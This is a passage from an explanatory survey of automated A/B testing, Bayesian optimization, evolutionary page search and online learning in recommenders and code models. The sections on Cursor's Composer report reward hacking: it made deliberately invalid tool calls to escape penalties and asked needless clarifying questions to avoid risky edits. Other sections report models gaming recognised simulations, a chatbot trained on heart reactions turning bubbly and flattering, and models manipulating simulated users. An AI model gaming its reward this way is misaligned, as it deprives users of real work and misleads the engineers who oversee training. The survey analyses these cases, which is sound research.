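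The fix that needs the least new statistics is an A/B test of the bandit's winner against the current version. One vendor in Mattos's interviews recommends that its clients first run the bandit on a small fraction of users and then run this test. The test also measures the metrics the bandit didn't use. However, it takes additional time, and half of its users see the version that turns out to be worse.

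That loss can be small even without a bandit. *Test & Roll* (2018) studies a plan in which a company tests two versions on a limited number of customers, then gives the winner to everyone else. The company chooses the test size to maximize profit rather than to reach statistical significance. In one of the paper's examples, the plan lost 0.22% of the achievable reward, compared with 0.03% for Thompson sampling. A company comparing only two versions may well accept that difference to get data that are easy to interpret.

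### Little is learned about the losers

All of these methods leave the losing arms poorly measured unless the company accepts worse results to show them to more people. For the shop whose pages convert 5.0% and 4.5% of visitors, splitting 100,000 visitors evenly gives a margin of error of about 0.26 points on the half-point difference. If 98% see the better page, the margin is about 0.92 points, even if the shop had fixed that split in advance. The worse page then has about 90 purchases, too few to tell whether it failed with phone users, new customers or everyone.

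This hardly matters for a headline that will be gone tomorrow. But Bing's ad links also hurt engagement at first, and the team had enough data to measure the harm and fix it. A bandit rewarded for engagement would have moved users away from the links, leaving the team with less data.

Williams and colleagues encountered this in a university course, where students who attempted a homework problem received the bare answer, a hint or a worked solution and rated how helpful it was. The team had set its Thompson sampler to count each rating ten times, so it concentrated on one option faster than usual. By the end, 60 students had seen the worked solution, six the hint and two the bare answer. The worked solution averaged 7.9 out of 10 and the bare answer 2.5, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. An instructor deciding whether to write worked solutions for the whole course would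 have had only two students' ratings of the bare answer for comparison.

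## Automatic tuning of settings and page designs

Much of an online product's behavior depends on numbers that engineers choose. A video service might predict how likely a user is to click on each video, finish it and share it, then give each prediction a weight and rank the videos by the total. Other numbers control how many videos enter the ranking and how many on the same topic may appear in a row. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) uses AI agents to adjust such numbers and describes weights and thresholds at three successive stages of a recommendation system.

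Letham, Karrer and colleagues write in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) that many systems run on constants that people chose after limited manual tuning, because live tests take time and use up scarce traffic. Testing every combination of settings is infeasible. Six settings with five possible values each make 15,625 combinations. Testing them all would take 2.3 billion users at 147,456 per variant, the number the shop in the first section needed to detect a 5% change in spending. A bandit that treated every combination as a separate arm would learn too slowly, as Amazon's did with only 48 layouts.

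### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization needs far fewer tests because it uses the results of tested combinations to predict the results of similar ones. A configuration is one complete set of values, with a number for every setting. People first choose the settings, the permitted range for each and the target metric. The software then works as follows:

1. It picks a few configurations spread evenly across the ranges and tests them.
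2. It fits a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that gives every untested configuration a predicted result and a margin of uncertainty.
3. It scores untested configurations with an acquisition function, a formula that rates how useful each one would be to test.
4. It tests the configuration with the highest score, adds the result to the data and returns to step 2, until it has used up the planned number of tests.

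A Gaussian process assumes that similar configurations have similar results. Suppose that before any test, the model predicts a 0% change in revenue for each configuration, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. One test then shows a gain of exactly 1%. If an untested configuration's result has correlation $\rho$ with the tested one, the model now predicts a gain of $\rho$ percent, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ points. The prediction is 0.9% with a standard deviation of 0.44 points for a close neighbor with a correlation of 0.9, and 0.5% with a standard deviation of 0.87 points for a more distant configuration with a correlation of 0.5.

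The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. For a metric that the company wants to raise, it is

$$\text{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, f(x)-f^*)\big] = (\mu-f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \qquad z=\frac{\mu-f^*}{\sigma},$$

where $f(x)$ is the unknown result of configuration $x$, $f^*$ the best result so far, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the model's prediction and standard deviation for $x$, and $\phi$ the height of the standard normal curve. In the example, the close neighbor scores 0.13 and the distant configuration 0.15. The software therefore tests the distant one next, although its predicted gain is smaller, because it has a better chance of being much better than 1%.

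The formula counts any result below $f^*$ as zero, however bad it is, because the company can keep the best configuration it has found. It leaves out the loss from showing users a bad configuration during the test, which a bandit's regret includes.

### Noisy results and constraints

In a live test, $f^*$ is uncertain, because the configuration with the best measured result may have scored well by chance. A common shortcut is to use the model's estimate in place of the true value. Letham and colleagues found that this often made the software propose clusters of similar configurations and explore too little. Their method draws many plausible sets of true results from the Gaussian process, calculates the expected improvement for each set and averages the values. They compared it with three other methods on four artificial problems, repeating each search 100 times with 50 tests per search. It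 did best on three problems and tied for best on the fourth.

Constraints enter as probabilities. For each guardrail, the software fits another Gaussian process and calculates the chance that a configuration stays within the limit. It then multiplies the expected improvement by these chances:

$$\text{EI}_c(x) = \text{EI}(x)\,\prod_j P\big(c_j(x)\le 0\big),$$

where $c_j(x)$ is positive if the configuration breaks limit $j$. Suppose the distant configuration has a 40% chance of meeting the only guardrail and the close neighbor a 90% chance. Their scores become 0.06 and 0.12, so the software now tests the neighbor first.

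Letham and colleagues used the method on a ranking system at Facebook. One part of the system, the indexer, gathered content from various sources and passed some of it on for ranking. The team tuned six of the indexer's settings to raise one metric while keeping another above a limit. They first tested 31 configurations at the same time, spread across the permitted ranges. The software then proposed three more, and with these the team found a configuration that met the limit and outperformed both the existing settings and the first 31. The paper gives the results relative to the largest effect instead of as percentages, so it doesn't show how large the gain was.

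The two metrics in this test tended to move in opposite directions, and the software proposed configurations close to the limit. This is expected when the target metric can improve only if the guardrail metric gets worse. In an ordinary A/B test, a guardrail catches the occasional harmful change, but a search like this tends to use most of the decline the guardrail allows. If the limit lets quality fall by 1%, the search will tend to use most of that 1%, so whoever sets the limit is deciding roughly how much quality users will lose.

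Facebook also tuned seven settings of the compiler that turns its code into machine instructions, to reduce processor time without increasing memory use. Engineers tested configurations on separate machines that replayed a sample of user traffic. After 30 evenly spread configurations, the software chose 70 more, nearly all of which used less processor time than the existing settings. The 83rd configuration was the best, and the results went into the public version of the compiler. People would have found it hard to work out good settings by reasoning, because settings that look unrelated can interfere with each other by affecting the same small, fast memory inside the processor.

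In the last step, either software chooses a winner using a fixed formula or people choose one themselves. Letham and colleagues write that teams often prefer to choose by hand after an A/B test, because the choice can have lasting effects and involves trade-offs between metrics.

### From Vizier to Ax

By 2017, Google had a shared internal service for this kind of search. *Google Vizier* (Moitra and Sculley, 2017) describes it as the company's standard tool for tuning machine learning models and other systems. The paper argues that a complex system becomes a black box once it is "easier to experiment with than to understand". The Morning Paper's *Google Vizier* (2017) lists automated A/B testing of Google's websites, including user interface settings, among the service's uses.

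Meta released its own tool, Ax, as open-source software in 2019 and version 1.0 in November 2025. By default, Ax uses a Gaussian process and a form of expected improvement. According to Meta (2025), thousands of its developers use Ax, and it can handle potentially hundreds of settings. Engineers use it to tune recommendation systems, improving key metrics without making others worse. Others have used it to choose the mix of training data for AI models and to design a faster-curing, low-carbon concrete for a data center. The method works on such different problems because it requires only the settings and the measured results, not a theory of how the settings produce the results.

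### A web page as a genome

A Gaussian process works well for numeric settings, where a small change usually has a small effect, but headlines and pictures have no such natural order. In September 2016, Sentient Technologies began selling Ascend, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to search among web page designs. It later became Ascend by Evolv.

A designer lists the parts of the page that may change and the options for each. *A Comparison of the Taguchi Method and Evolutionary Optimization in Multivariate Testing* (2018) gives the example of a page with four changeable parts, which have 2, 4, 5 and 3 options, making 120 possible pages. The software writes each choice as a row of zeros with a single 1, so the third of five options is 00100. The four rows are joined into a string of 14 digits, the page's genome.

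Ascend starts with the current page and makes new ones by changing a single part of it. It shows each page to a small number of visitors, typically about 2,000, and measures the conversion rate. It then makes more pages by combining parts from two existing ones, choosing those with higher conversion rates more often, and sometimes changes one part at random. After testing the new pages alongside the old ones, it keeps the better half and repeats the process.

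In *Ascend by Evolv*, Miikkulainen, Brundage and colleagues report a test on a website that connects people with online courses. The site's designers chose nine elements of a search box, with two to nine options each, which made 381,024 possible designs. Over 60 days in late 2016, Ascend tested 111 of them in about 599,000 user interactions. It estimated that the best design converted 8.22% of visitors, compared with 5.61% for the existing one, a gain of 46.6%. The tested designs also did better on average than the existing one, so the site didn't lose conversions by running the test.

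The winning page's estimated conversion rate is likely to be too high, because the software uses the same data to pick the winner and to estimate its rate. Suppose 20 pages all have a true conversion rate of 5% and each gets 2,000 visitors. The luckiest page will show a rate of about 5.9% on average, an apparent gain of 18%. The team therefore ran a separate A/B test of the top three designs, and the best one beat the existing page by 43.5%.

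This is good evidence that the new design was better, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the test had only about 6,500 user interactions. If each of the four pages got an equal share of them, and the existing page again converted 5.61% of visitors, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 13% to 74%.

In *Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2019) propose building this kind of check into the search. Their version saves the best pages from every generation and compares them again at the end, using a bandit that drops the weakest page after each round. In simulations, it found better pages than a version without the final comparison, even with slightly less total traffic.

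### Combinations that people would not test

The course website's designers called Ascend "the ugly widget generator". The existing search box looked restrained, but the winning designs had bright backgrounds. Miikkulainen and colleagues think the bright backgrounds worked because their color stood out from the blue banner above without competing with it, and that a white button with black text was clearest against them.

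An effect that depends on a combination is easy to miss. Suppose four versions of a page have these conversion rates:

| | Blue button | White button |
|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 5.0% (current page) | 4.8% |
| Bright background | 4.7% | 6.5% |

A team that tests one change at a time would reject both the white button and the bright background, so it would never test the page that combines them, which has a 6.5% conversion rate. Ascend also starts with single changes, but it can still use slightly worse pages as parents, so a new page may inherit the background from one and the button from the other.

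The main argument for automatic search is that it can find such combinations. Miikkulainen and colleagues used simulations to compare evolutionary search with the Taguchi method, which tries a small, balanced set of combinations and assumes that each part of the page has an independent effect. Evolutionary search found better pages at every level of traffic when the parts interacted. When they didn't, the Taguchi method found equally good pages, but only after about a million visitors.

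This matters more on some pages than others, as Amazon's tests showed. *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2020) reports that Ascend routinely improved on human designs by 10% to 200% across hundreds of web interfaces, but the people who built Ascend also wrote most of the research on it.

Designers don't always let the search find unusual combinations. In *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation*, Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues (2017) complain that customers used to A/B testing often allowed as few elements and options as possible and adopted the first big improvement instead of letting the search continue. They call this the product's main limitation. But a small range also keeps the software from showing visitors something the designers would never approve. A company can search widely and still keep some control by checking each option and allowing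 many combinations, although options that look fine separately may look bad together.

### Azure Personalizer

Ax and Ascend usually finish with a configuration that someone can inspect before it ships. Microsoft's Azure Personalizer went further by automating both the choice of content and the tuning of the software that made the choice. In the inner loop, a contextual bandit picked content for each user and learned from the rewards. An outer loop called Auto-Optimize searched for better learning settings for the bandit.

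Microsoft's guide explains that Auto-Optimize ran periodically, at times the service chose, usually on the last two weeks of logged data. It used off-policy evaluation to estimate the average reward that other learning settings would have earned. It then replaced the current settings if the new ones met two conditions:

- Their estimated average reward was higher.
- The lower end of their 95% confidence interval was above the lower end of the current settings' interval.

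Suppose the current settings earn 0.30 per decision, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.32. New settings with an estimate of 0.35 and an interval from 0.26 to 0.44 would fail because the estimate is too uncertain. But settings with an estimate of 0.31 and an interval from 0.29 to 0.33 would pass, even though three quarters of each interval overlaps the other.

Microsoft calls these criteria strict, but they don't require a statistically significant improvement. When the two intervals are equally wide, the condition on the lower ends adds nothing to the condition on the averages. The search also compares many settings on the same data, so some will look better by luck. Replacing settings with equally good ones does little harm, as Scott argued about web pages. A faulty reward is more dangerous because both loops rely on it. If the log counts some purchases twice, the bandit will favor the content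 with the extra purchases, and Auto-Optimize will favor the learning settings that do this most effectively.

Auto-Optimize was on by default for new customers, but customers could turn it off. It was particularly useful to companies that ran Personalizer for many online shops, because they didn't have to tune each shop's settings by hand. A report listed up to 24 past runs, with the estimated rewards and whether the settings had changed, so people could review changes only after they took effect.

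Personalizer offered a more cautious way to start a bandit, called apprentice mode. The website kept using its existing rules while the bandit learned to predict what those rules would choose. According to Microsoft, a customer could switch the bandit on once it matched the rules' choices 60% to 80% of the time. This level of matching showed that the data connection worked and that the information about users was relevant. To find out whether the bandit would do better than the rules, the customer had to run it live. Microsoft also recommended A/B tests for effects that the reward didn't measure, such as whether a layout that gets shoppers to check out earlier also makes them spend less.

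Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer resources in September 2023 and scheduled the service's retirement for 1 October 2026. It advised customers to move to learning-loop, an open-source project.

### Software that starts the next test

In other systems, people design the variants and software automates the sequence of tests. Such automation was rare in the 141 studies reviewed by Quin, Weyns and colleagues. *Automating Pipelines of A/B Tests with Population Split* (Quin and Weyns, 2023) describes one of these systems, AutoPABS. An operator specifies a series of A/B tests and rules for moving between them, such as testing the checkout page next if the new product page wins. The software runs a test, checks which rule applies and launches the next test automatically. It can also divide users into groups, for instance by how likely they are to buy, and run different tests on each group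 at the same time.

Quin and Weyns tried AutoPABS on a demonstration web store, so their results don't show how it would perform at a company. Because AutoPABS doesn't invent anything to test, a person can still read every variant and every rule before the first test begins, but the system can't find a combination that its operator overlooked.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Experimentation* (Ros, 2022) presents COMBO, a toolkit that runs live experiments with many variables at once and can adapt software to different groups of users. Ros calculates that 46 random yes-or-no attributes would be enough to put every person in Sweden in a separate group, and that far fewer would make the results impossible for a person to survey. Ros also concludes from a study of 12 companies that experimentation doesn't suit all software. Playing one level of a mobile game is easy to measure, but the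 more complex the user's problem is, the harder it is to tell which version solves it better. An automatic search needs such a measure even more than a reviewer does, because it has no other basis for choosing a version.

### Why a setting won

With all of these tools, people still choose what may vary and by how much, which metric should rise and which limits apply, and they often choose the final configuration too. But they no longer get an explanation for each change. When someone at Bing proposed longer ad headlines, the proposal included an idea of why users might respond. An automated search might raise one ranking weight from 0.30 to 0.47 and lower another from 0.80 to 0.62 only because its model predicted a good result with those values.

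Ax can partly explain the results by estimating how much each setting contributed to them and plotting the trade-offs between metrics. An engineer might learn that most of a gain came from giving more weight to recent posts. The estimates and plots wouldn't show whether users value fresh information or are clicking on alarming stories that tend to be new, and the company might want to keep the change only if users value fresh information.

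People can also study the winner and guess why it won, as the Ascend team did with its bright backgrounds. It's easy to find an explanation that fits a single result, but a team can test it. If the background won because it contrasted with the blue banner, other contrasting colors should work about as well, and changing the banner to match the background should remove most of the gain.

When no one knows why a design won, it is also hard to predict how long it will keep working. Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues observe that good designs gradually lose their advantage as seasons and trends change. They suggest repeating the search every few months or, better, running it continuously on a small share of the traffic and adopting a new design whenever it does significantly better than the old one.

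## Models that keep training on live user behavior

When automatic tuning raises a ranking weight from 0.30 to 0.47, an engineer can read the two numbers. Changes to a large machine learning model are harder to read because it has millions or billions of weights, and training changes many of them slightly at a time. Companies usually train a model on stored data, test it and release it as a new version. With continuous online learning, the model continues to train on users' behavior after release, and new weights keep replacing the old ones.

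When a model keeps training on live user behavior, each change is far smaller than a feature like Bing's ad links, which an employee could describe in a sentence and give a reason for trying. A weight update may happen only because one person clicked on one ad.

### Google's ad-click model

When someone searches on Google, an auction decides which ads appear and in what order, based partly on the predicted probability that the user will click on each ad. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the model that makes these predictions, billions of times a day. Its inputs include the query, the ad's text and other data about the ad. Each possible input, such as a particular word, has its own weight. The model adds up the weights of the inputs that are present and converts the sum into a probability $p$.

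The result then comes back as $y$, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. In the basic version of the method, each weight $w_i$ whose input $x_i$ was present changes according to

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta_i\,(p-y)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step. Suppose the model predicted a 2% chance of a click, the learning rate is 0.1 and each input that is present counts as 1. A click raises each of these weights by 0.098, and a non-click lowers it by 0.002. One click therefore offsets about 49 non-clicks, so the prediction settles where people click one time in 50. If they start clicking more often, the weights rise without anyone deciding that they should.

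The model trains on a stream of clicks and non-clicks, using each example only once. Because clicks are rare, the software keeps every search that led to a click and only a fraction of the others, then gives that fraction extra weight to make up for the searches it dropped. It copies the trained model to many data centers. McMahan and colleagues stress that the model has to update quickly, but they don't say how often.

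The gains they report come from improving the learning method. For instance, they gave each weight its own learning rate, which falls as evidence accumulates. The weight of a common word therefore changes slowly, while that of a rare word can still change quickly. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Separate learning rates reduced the shortfall from a perfect AUC by 11.2%, and they considered even a 1% reduction large for their system.

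People still chose the inputs and the learning method, and they tested changes to either on logged data before using live traffic. Monitoring the model as it learned took little extra computation. The software recorded each prediction before training on the outcome, so every example tested the model first, and it totaled the errors every hour. Because an average can hide worse predictions in one country or on one topic, the team built a display called GridViz that colors each group's result by how it compares with a baseline. It shows engineers which groups' predictions got worse, but not which weights are responsible.

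The predictions also influence the data the model learns from, because an ad that isn't shown can't get clicks. McMahan and colleagues note that this feedback loop rules out theoretical guarantees for the corrections they apply to the predictions.

### Monolith

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built a system called Monolith to shorten the delay between a user's action and the model's response. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) argues that a user's interests can change from one minute to the next, so a recommendation model should learn from new behavior as quickly as possible.

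Their models keep a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user and item, and a neural network shared by all users. When someone clicks on or likes an item, the software matches the action with the information the model had when it recommended the item. If the action comes days later, as a purchase might, the software retrieves that information from disk. Training servers use the matched examples to update the weights and send the changes to the servers that make recommendations.

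The embeddings that have changed go out about once a minute. Liu and colleagues calculate that 100,000 changed embeddings with 1,024 numbers each take up about 400 megabytes, compared with several terabytes for a typical whole model. The shared network changes more slowly, so its weights go out once a day, when traffic is lowest. A recommendation made in the afternoon may combine embeddings from a minute ago with a network from the night before, so a reviewer would have no single version of the model to approve.

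More frequent updates made the predictions more accurate. The team trained a model on five days of ad clicks from a public dataset, then simulated the next two days. The AUC was about 79.4% without further training, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with updates every half hour. In a live A/B test on one of ByteDance's ad models, online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues don't explain why the live gain was so much larger. AUC measures only how well a model predicts behavior, so neither test measured whether users were better off.

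Monolith saves a full copy of the training weights only once a day. If a server fails, that server loses up to a day of learning, which the team estimates would affect 15,000 of 15 million daily users about once every ten days. That is a small loss for a random failure. But if the model learned something harmful at noon, engineers using these copies to undo it would have to return to the previous day's weights and lose the morning's useful learning too.

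### Cursor Tab

Language models produce text that people read and act on, whereas click models predict a single number. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings to train GPT-4o, but its staff tried the result before it shipped as a single update. Cursor, a code editor, began releasing new model weights to users several times a day. The product has since become Grok Build (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

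Cursor first used this approach for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. Too many wrong suggestions distract programmers, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If the probability of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

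$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore gets the highest reward by showing a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Training uses a policy gradient method. The model is a policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, that gives each possible action $a$ a probability in each situation $s$. The direction in which to change the weights is

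$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $J$ is the average reward and $R$ the reward for one action. In practice, the software makes actions that earned a positive reward more likely and those that earned a negative one less likely.

The formula requires actions chosen by the current model. After an update, the existing data come from the previous model, so Cursor has to deploy the new weights to see how users react to them. Deploying a checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Unlike in an A/B test, each deployment also produces the data used to train the next update.

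The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 30. The number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49, so most of the benefit came from interrupting people less often.

Jackson and colleagues contrast this with GitHub Copilot, a competing tool. According to a 2022 analysis, Copilot used a separate filter to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. The filter had 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. An engineer could read the inputs and change the threshold directly. In Tab, the same decision is spread across the model's weights, and engineers influence it by changing the reward and retraining the model.

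Small choices about how to collect the reward can also affect what the model learns. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) presents an open version of Cursor's method for another code editor. The software records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A user who accepts a long suggestion after checking it for 12 seconds would be counted as rejecting it, so training could favor suggestions that people can approve quickly. The team had too few users to test the method on, so it used an AI model as the judge. The average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but the model was also trained on that judge's ratings, so the gain doesn't show that programmers would prefer the new suggestions.

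### Composer

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that can edit several files, run commands and respond to further instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process in March 2026:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and the editor records how they respond to it.
2. Software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes.
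3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. The new checkpoint runs through a set of automated tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys it, and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours. Most of Composer's training still happens in simulated coding environments, where the software can run the same task many times and compare the attempts. Cursor also trains on real sessions because users are harder to simulate than computers. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, gives another reason in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A model can sometimes recognize a simulated environment, and it then tries tricks to earn a higher reward there.

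Learning from real users is inefficient because each request produces only one attempt, so training needs large batches of data. The model must also already be good, because people would stop using a bad one and it would get no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that supplied part of the infrastructure, said in the same interview that a failure with a real user gives that person a bad experience, whereas a failed simulation wastes some computing time. Cassano described the feedback as signals that a user was happy or sad with the model's output. The interviewer asked about the reward used in Composer's training and was told it was secret.

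Cursor reports that in A/B testing of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are useful improvements, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Part of Composer's reward also comes from its edits, so the first measure may be close to what training was designed to raise.

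An A/B test can measure the combined effect of many updates, but the effect of a single update is usually too small to detect. Suppose 80% of edits stay in the code and the 2.28% gain builds up evenly over 20 updates. By the sample-size formula for an ordinary A/B test, detecting the whole gain takes about 7,700 edits in each group, while detecting one update's share takes about 3.1 million, or 400 times as many. With an update every five hours, the next checkpoint would be ready before a long test had finished. Cursor's automated tests are faster, but they check for significant declines, so twenty declines of 0.1% could each pass and add up to 2%.

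### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions

Composer learned two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or work in the terminal. Cursor's software discarded any training example with an invalid call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

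Cursor hasn't published the reward, but a simple version shows why this worked. Suppose a good result earns 1 and a bad one −1. On a task that Composer fails 80% of the time, a genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely. Broken calls are left out of training, so they are never penalized and become a larger share of what the model does. The automated tests might easily have missed the problem, since a model that breaks its calls mostly on tasks it would have failed anyway loses few points.

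Engineers fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the behavior, but to fix it, someone had to connect it to the rule for discarding data. Discarding invalid records is an ordinary way to clean data, and it would have been harmless if Composer hadn't been able to influence which records were invalid.

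The second problem was harder to recognize. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, so it could lose reward for bad code but not for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. With the simple reward above, a question earns 0, so it is the better choice whenever an edit is more likely to fail than succeed. However rarely Composer edited, the reward never favored a risky edit over another question. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply.

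Tab also gets zero reward for doing nothing, and in its case this works as intended. A programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing, but someone who asks Composer for a change and gets a needless question has to answer it before any work is done.

Cursor's engineers noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize it. To do this, they had to track a number that wasn't itself the goal and decide that its decline was bad. They couldn't decide that from the edit rate alone, because Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous and to avoid unnecessary edits, so a modest decline might have been an improvement.

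For both fixes, people examined the model's behavior, found the rule that had encouraged it and changed that rule for every later checkpoint, and they didn't need to read the weights. They had to work quickly because, with a new checkpoint every five hours, a problem that goes unnoticed for a week can affect 33 of them.

### What users can expose

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking, or raising the reward without serving its purpose, is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, because the model can exploit every step between the user's action and the reward. But they argue that cheating is harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". They write that if the reward captures what users want, a model that raises it must be better, and each attempted hack becomes a bug report.

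This is true almost by definition if the condition holds, but it held for neither of Composer's hacks. A broken tool call may well have annoyed users, but the software discarded the example along with any sign of their annoyance. A needless question could annoy them too, but it produced no edit to count against the model. In both cases the reward favored the wrong behavior even though real users were involved, and an engineer had to recognize the hack as a bug.

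The argument is stronger for faults that users notice and react to in a way the software records. A programmer will probably delete code that doesn't run, but may unknowingly keep code with a security flaw for months, so that code may count as a success.

Users can also give positive feedback to responses that exploit the reward signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's AI chatbot to produce responses that people would mark with a heart, called a Love reaction. Hearts seemed a good signal because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. But only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, often during a friendly goodbye.

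The team trained a reward model, a program that scores text, to predict the chance of a heart. They combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety and compared three versions of the chatbot in a live A/B test:

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | Baseline |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% |
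| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% |

In the test with real users, the version trained hardest to earn hearts got the most hearts, though by Cursor's reasoning the test should have exposed a version that had learned to cheat. Han and colleagues found that too much weight on this reward led the model to repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and that scores for helpfulness and safety fell as the weight rose. When they read responses themselves to see what had changed, the most visible difference was a bubblier tone.

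People did give more hearts, but as with GPT-4o, the test measured the same kind of approval that the model had been trained to win. Researchers have also seen models trained on feedback from simulated users learn to manipulate those users. Cursor's measures are more closely tied to useful work than hearts are, so its users probably expose more of the faults. How many they expose depends on the reward, which outsiders can't examine.

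### Meta's ad-text model

Meta kept people more closely involved when it trained a model to write ads. Its Text Generation tool suggests other versions of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser decides which to use. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model called AdLlama for this tool, using results from past ads.

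The team started with several versions of ads that people had written and tested. The versions had the same picture and target audience but different text, so the team could attribute a difference in click rate to the wording. They trained a reward model on about 7 million such pairs to predict which text would get the higher click rate. It was right about 57% of the time on pairs it hadn't seen, compared with 50% for guessing. The team then trained AdLlama to write text with a higher predicted score, with penalties for straying too far from the original model and for writing too much.

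The A/B test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 American advertisers. Half had AdLlama in their tool, and the others had a model that Meta had trained only to imitate good examples. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The difference is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which suggests that they liked more of the suggestions. The test measured clicks instead of purchases, which were too rare to give a clear signal.

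During training, the predicted score kept rising after the text had started to get worse. AdLlama produced irrelevant or repetitive ads that the reward model still scored highly. The team therefore chose which checkpoint to keep by using a second reward model trained on different data and having people compare a small number of texts, rather than taking the checkpoint with the highest score.

They had time for this because AdLlama was trained only once, on old data, and did not keep learning during the test. Jiang and colleagues suggest that retraining AdLlama repeatedly on the results of its own ads would let it respond to new trends. But people would have to choose a checkpoint again for each round, which at Composer's pace would mean several times a day.

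### Agents that learn while people use them

*Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues for shortening the loop further. It claims that a system leaves "performance on the table indefinitely" if it receives rewards after deployment but people decide when and how it updates. This is fair when the reward is accurate, but when it isn't, as with Composer's discarded tool calls, waiting gives people time to find the mistake before the model has learned much from it.

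Several research systems extend this kind of learning to AI agents in general. *CLaaS* (2026) trains the model behind the interface that programs already use to send it messages, so an agent can keep its existing software as the model improves. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) learns from whatever follows an agent's action, such as a user's correction, a repeated question or the output of a program. A separate server does the training so the agent can keep responding.

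*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for learning from real tasks, which often produce an error message or a written reply instead of a numerical reward. The method extracts lessons from this text, trains them into the model's weights, and deploys the improved model to gather more experience. An agent can also keep such lessons as notes that it reads before each task. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares these two approaches and recommends developing them together. Notes are easier to review because a person can open the file and delete a bad lesson. Removing a lesson from the weights usually means going back to an older checkpoint or training again.

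In August 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* still described shipping an improved checkpoint several times a day. Cursor has also used data from its users to train a larger model, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI. They trained it on trillions of tokens that included people's interactions with code and software tools.

Longer tasks may slow the cycle. In early 2026, Composer usually got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but an agent that works alone for several hours gets its feedback later. Jackson and colleagues expect that feedback to be clearer, because the user judges finished work. A longer cycle would also leave more time to examine each checkpoint.

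Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. If 100 companies each had a model that updated once a day, there would be 100 new checkpoints to check daily, each with far fewer users to reveal a problem. A personal agent that learns from its owner's corrections has only one user, so its updates can't be tested by randomly assigning users to treatment and control groups.

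## AI agents that propose, test and rank changes

In all the methods described so far, people set the bounds of the search. Cursor's engineers, for example, wrote the reward that Composer trained on and rewrote it when it led to unwanted behavior. An AI agent built on a large language model can now read a product's code and past experiment results, write a change that nobody had listed as an option, and give a reason for trying it.

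### YouTube's two agents

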